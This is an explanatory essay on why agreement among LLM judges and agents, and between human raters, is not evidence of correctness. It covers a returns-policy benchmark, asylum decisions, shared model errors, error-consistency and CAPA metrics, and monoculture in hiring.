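Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a researcher can work out which sets of answers raters accept only if the form has a separate option for each possible set, even if raters never make mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, the form only needs to add "both are reasonable" and tell raters to choose it whenever it applies. Seven outcomes would need 127 options, so tick boxes are more practical.

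Guerdan and colleagues examined the practical effect by choosing among five judge models for filtering toxic comments. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so some people in it might also have accepted "toxic". Nobody measured how likely this was, so the researchers tried different probabilities. Up to 20%, the judge that most often matched the majority of people was also the best filter. At 30%, the judge that best matched the majority made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, while another judge reached 84%. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that a judge selected with forced-choice ratings can perform up to 31% worse than one selected with sets of acceptable answers.

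### Fifteen conversations with two ratings each

People also disagreed about how well the DRIP-R agents had performed. Three experts scored finished conversations from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects, including policy adherence, and two of them scored each of 15 conversations. Their two scores were the same 23% of the time and within one point of each other 72% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.04.

Borkakoty and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ambiguity of the cases and cite GAIN for a similar reading. They believe the experts agreed on the general direction and differed only on the exact number. The 72% is weak evidence for this, because two people scoring at random over the whole scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% if they used only the top three scores. Also, if the experts had mostly agreed on which conversations were better, weighted kappa should have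 been well above zero.

A loose rubric could explain the result at least as well. One of the 11 aspects is whether the agent's answers were too long, which has little to do with the returns policy. The three people who checked the GAIN scenarios also used a five-point scale, and their alphas were 0.64 to 0.78 for plausibility, clarity and difficulty. A five-point scale therefore doesn't always lead to disagreement, though short scenarios may be easier to judge than long conversations.

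The sample is also tiny, as each pair of experts shared only five conversations. Exact agreement was 33% for one pair and 9% for another, but the pairs scored different conversations, so we can't tell whether the people or the conversations caused the difference. Borkakoty and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and the scale is subjective. Scores for each aspect on more conversations would help to separate the explanations. If ambiguity were the cause, the experts should agree on length and disagree on policy adherence.

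### Asylum judges in the same building

Professionals can disagree just as much when the stakes are far higher. In the United States, people qualify for asylum if they have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

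No two judges in these data decided the same application, so kappa can't be calculated. Their grant rates can still be compared because clerks assign cases at random. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a research centre that collects court records, likens this to a drug trial. Judges with enough cases receive an equivalent mix of applicants, so differences in those rates can't be due to the merits of the cases.

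With these grant rates, the two judges could have agreed on at most 17% of applications if they had decided the same ones, made up of the 5% that the strict judge granted and the 12% that the generous judge refused. Their kappa could be at most about 0.01. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed on 21.1% of the DRIP-R subsample, with seven outcomes to choose from instead of two. The two judges are an extreme pair, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average.

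Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that asylum grant rates varied with the judge's gender and previous career, which suggests that judges' dispositions affect their decisions. Ambiguity may also contribute to the disagreement, as may differing assessments of the facts. Judges have to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth, and the researchers expected those decisions to vary more than the application of the law.

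A first decision in this system may not be final. When an asylum officer doesn't grant an application, the case usually goes to an immigration judge for a new hearing. The applicant can then appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and to a federal court, and these appeals can correct a decision. Courts also follow precedent, meaning that they try to decide similar cases as earlier courts did, which can bring later decisions closer together. Kappa for the first decisions would reflect neither effect, so it would count a refusal that a higher court reverses the same as one that stands.

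These safeguards worked poorly in asylum cases. One federal appeals court was more than 12 times as likely as another to rule for applicants from the same group of countries. The Board kept most of its decisions private, so other judges could learn little from them. In 2006 the US attorney general ordered a review of the disparities, but TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) still found large differences between judges.

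Separate runs of a model set no precedent for one another. A decision about headphones tested for two hours affects the next such case only if somebody adds it to the policy. The closest thing to an appeal in DRIP-R is escalation. If one model grants a refund and another escalates the case to a colleague who also grants it, both customers get their money, but the table records a disagreement.

### What a fair comparison would need

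People and models should decide the same cases on the same facts. Staff trained in the returns policy could read the same frozen conversations as the models, including some in which the policy allows only one outcome. Everyone would choose one outcome, as they would at work, and then tick all the outcomes they find acceptable. If they chose different outcomes but ticked nearly the same set, they would differ in preference rather than in how they read the policy.

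A shop could also use its past decisions if it had assigned requests to staff at random. Otherwise, some employees may have had harder cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* warns against comparing judges from different courts for this reason. Chinese applicants succeed in more than 65% of cases and Mexican applicants in 15%, so a court's grant rates depend on who applies there.

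The comparison must use the same measure for models and people, such as pairwise agreement. Some of the people should also decide the same cases twice, a few weeks apart. The human figures from GAIN and DRIP-R include no such repeats, so they mix differences between people with each person's own inconsistency.

The right model figure to compare with human agreement depends on the question. To find out whether automation would make decisions more consistent, a shop should compare agreement between its clerks with a single model's agreement with itself. In a shop with many clerks, two customers with the same request will usually get different clerks, so the shop treats them alike as often as two clerks agree. If one model handles every request, the rate is how often that model agrees with itself. Agreement between different models is the right comparison for testing whether the policy leads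 different readers to the same outcome.

Borkakoty and colleagues say their next step is to compare the models' decisions with people's on the same scenarios. The 40 existing requests would give only a rough answer. If two clerks agreed on 40% of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between clerks and models would probably take several hundred different requests.

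## Why high agreement does not show that models are right

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. Three models apply this rule, but all of them count the days from the order instead. They decide four constructed requests:

| Request | Days since order | Days since delivery | Correct outcome | Models A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 12 | 9 | Refund | Refund |
| Desk lamp | 28 | 25 | Refund | Refund |
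| Backpack | 34 | 27 | Refund | Denial |
| Toaster | 45 | 41 | Denial | Denial |

The full-agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1 for every pair of models, yet every model denies the customer with the backpack a refund that the policy clearly grants. Each model agrees with the correct outcomes on 75% of requests, with a kappa of 0.5. If the shop corrected only model C, model C's decisions would all be right, but the full-agreement rate would fall to 75%.

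### Diagnosing mistakes in maths lessons

The same gap appears in real data. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work out why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from online maths lessons. The codebook had five labels for reasons, such as a calculation slip or a misunderstanding of the underlying maths (a "conceptual gap"), and a sixth for excerpts with too little information. Two researchers labelled the excerpts separately, then settled their differences without seeing the models' answers.

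| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Each model and the human consensus | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority label and the human consensus | 0.568 |
| The two researchers before their discussion | 0.588 |

The majority label did no better than the best single model. Voting removes errors only if the models make them on different excerpts, and these models all tended to diagnose conceptual gaps. They gave this diagnosis in 61% of their labels for calculation slips, though there were only six such excerpts, and in 35% of their labels for the 21 excerpts that the researchers considered impossible to diagnose. In one of those 21, the recording became unclear before the pupil finished answering, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

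The human consensus may contain errors too. The researchers initially disagreed on 29 excerpts, and each model matched their consensus about as well as the researchers had first matched each other. The models may therefore simply have applied the codebook more uniformly than people do. Each model's label was also the most common of three runs, which tends to raise agreement between models that lean towards the same label. But uniform use of the codebook doesn't justify a diagnosis when the pupil's answer is missing, so the undiagnosable excerpts are the best evidence that the models share an error.

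### Consistent answers that are wrong

High self-agreement does not guarantee that a model is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA, a graduate-level test with four options per question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers to a GPQA question were the same, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

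Self-agreement still rose with accuracy in every comparison, although the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping as soon as a model's answers converged would have taken 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

Many of GPT-4.1's consistent errors recurred. It was consistently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who tested it. Ding gave 46 of the same questions to three Claude models and counted how often they chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1. The last column adjusts for each model's preference for particular letters, because GPT-4.1 chose "D" too rarely regardless of what the option said.

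| Claude model | Questions that both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The difference for Opus is not statistically significant, and Ding describes the whole comparison as exploratory. Some questions may also have a faulty answer key, in which case good models would all choose the same answer and be marked wrong.

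*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports that more consistent models are more prone to mistakes. In DRIP-R, GPT-4.1 was twice as self-consistent as GPT-5, but a judge model rated their decisions about equally well justified.

### How to measure shared errors

Two accurate models are both right most of the time, so they match often even if their errors have nothing in common. *Error consistency* corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa calculated from whether each model was right or wrong on each item. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is:

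a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

Suppose two models decide 100 clear return requests and each gets 90 right. Chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. If both are wrong on seven requests, and each is wrong on three more that the other gets right, they match on 94. Error consistency is then (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on only one request. *Beyond accuracy* used this measure to compare people with image classifiers, and it acknowledges that the name is imprecise because shared correct answers count too.

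Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA, for multiple-choice questions. It starts from the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o) that the two models give to each option o:

observed agreement = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

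This is the same sum that gave the agreement between two unstable models. If a researcher knows only the chosen answers, each chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others 0. With p̄₁ and p̄₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, the other part is:

chance agreement = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

The first product is the chance that both are right. The rest is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA then combines observed and chance agreement using the same formula as kappa.

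For example, suppose two models decide 100 clear requests with four possible outcomes. Each gets 80 right, and both are wrong on ten of the requests. For CAPA, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3 = 0.653. If the models choose the same wrong outcome on eight of those ten, observed agreement is 0.78 and CAPA is 0.37. If their wrong outcomes always differ, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. Error consistency is 0.38 in both cases.

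### How similar models' errors are

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

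| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers.

Both studies calculate chance agreement as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two absurd ones, models can agree on the plausible one simply because they can rule out the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth, which could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

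The problem disappears when there are only two options, as in a test of judge models by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For equally accurate models, this correlation is essentially the same as error consistency. The formula for the effective number of related scenarios also works for judges:

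3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Three judges from three companies provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, provide about as much as 3.5. These numbers describe how much the judges' average error varies, but they don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Adjusting for question difficulty left the correlation between the leading models almost unchanged. Faulty answer keys are harder to rule out as a cause. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, the correlation for the ten open judges hardly changed, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the questions. For models that are wrong on only 8%, a few wrong reference answers could account for much of the correlation.

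Shared errors also affect how judge models score agents. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. In DRIP-R, GPT-5.4 rated the decisions of Qwen, the only agent not made by OpenAI, as by far the least justified. Qwen's low rating may come partly from the judge's similarity to the other three agents.

### When several outcomes are defensible

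CAPA needs a correct answer to calculate chance agreement, though not observed agreement. Without a correct answer, a researcher has to calculate chance agreement from how often each model chooses each outcome, as Cohen's kappa does. Goel and colleagues reject this method for multiple-choice questions because the letters A to D have no fixed meaning. Return outcomes such as "full refund" do have a fixed meaning, so kappa works for them. Kappa measures how similarly two models choose, but it can't show whether they share errors.

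Evaluators can keep part of the error measure by listing the defensible outcomes for each request and counting anything else as an error. If the policy allows a denial or an escalation for a late return, a full refund is wrong, and two models that both grant it share an error. Error consistency can then be calculated as before. This test is weak when the lists are long. Annotators found an average of 4.1 of the seven DRIP-R outcomes plausible for each request, so an agent that chose at random would be counted as right about 59% of the time.

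Agreement above chance doesn't even show that the models interpret the policy alike. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Kappa already corrects for a general preference for one letter, so something in the individual strings must have led the models to the same choice. Similarly, a customer's phrasing could lead several models to the same outcome even if the phrasing is irrelevant to the policy.

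### The same refusal everywhere

If all models make the same decision on a request, the outcome doesn't depend on which model a customer gets. This is fair in the sense that like cases are treated alike. But if the decision is wrong, the customer can't get a correct one from another of these models.

At a returns desk, shared errors matter mostly for appeals, because customers can't go to a different shop for their refund. Suppose all the errors were wrongful refusals for the two models that each got 90 of 100 clear requests right. If the second model reviewed the first one's refusals, it would reverse only three of the ten wrongful ones. If their errors were independent, it would reverse nine.

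Rejected job applicants can apply elsewhere, but other employers may use similar screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied four million applications to 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, had built all the screening models, which scored applicants on online games and were not language models. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had rejected applicants at random at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

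It is normal for more applicants to be rejected everywhere than chance would predict, because any sensible screening will repeatedly reject unsuitable applicants. However, Bommasani and colleagues calculated that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one of the models. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. Applicants in that experiment failed everywhere about as often as independent decisions would predict, although test applications may vary less in quality than real ones.

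Using different language models may not help much. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms were each randomly assigned a model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. A single shared model would have left out 75%, since every firm would have interviewed the same people.

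Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that this overstates the harm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms rank applicants alike or differently, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up. Shared rankings can even help people with little time to apply, because they reduce the advantage of applying to many firms. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

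Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument doesn't hold if each firm hires everyone above a fixed standard. Refunds work this way. A shop doesn't have a fixed number to give out, so a wrongful refusal doesn't free up a refund for someone else.

### Agreement where the rule is clear

On clear requests, where the policy allows only one outcome, two models that disagree can't both be right. If they agree on 80% of these requests, at least one is wrong on the other 20%, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90%. Measuring pairwise agreement on clear requests can therefore prove that there are errors without an answer key, but it can't show how many errors the models share, even when agreement is high.

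Uniform decisions also make some errors easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm makes every decision, investigators can trace discrimination to its rankings instead of separating the effects of many algorithms. The shop whose models all count from the order date could find the mistake by checking a few late deliveries, then correct it for everyone.

Neither a high nor a low kappa is a goal in itself. A shop could reach a kappa of 1 by running the same stable model under three names, and every customer with a late delivery would still lose the refund. It could also lower its average kappa by adding a model that decides at random. Useful diversity has limits too. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open judges to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT,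 Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, even though their errors were highly correlated.

For clear requests, a shop should measure accuracy directly, because models that are always right will also agree. For ambiguous requests, it may still want every customer to get the same outcome. If so, it has to choose that outcome, write it into the policy and test the models against it.
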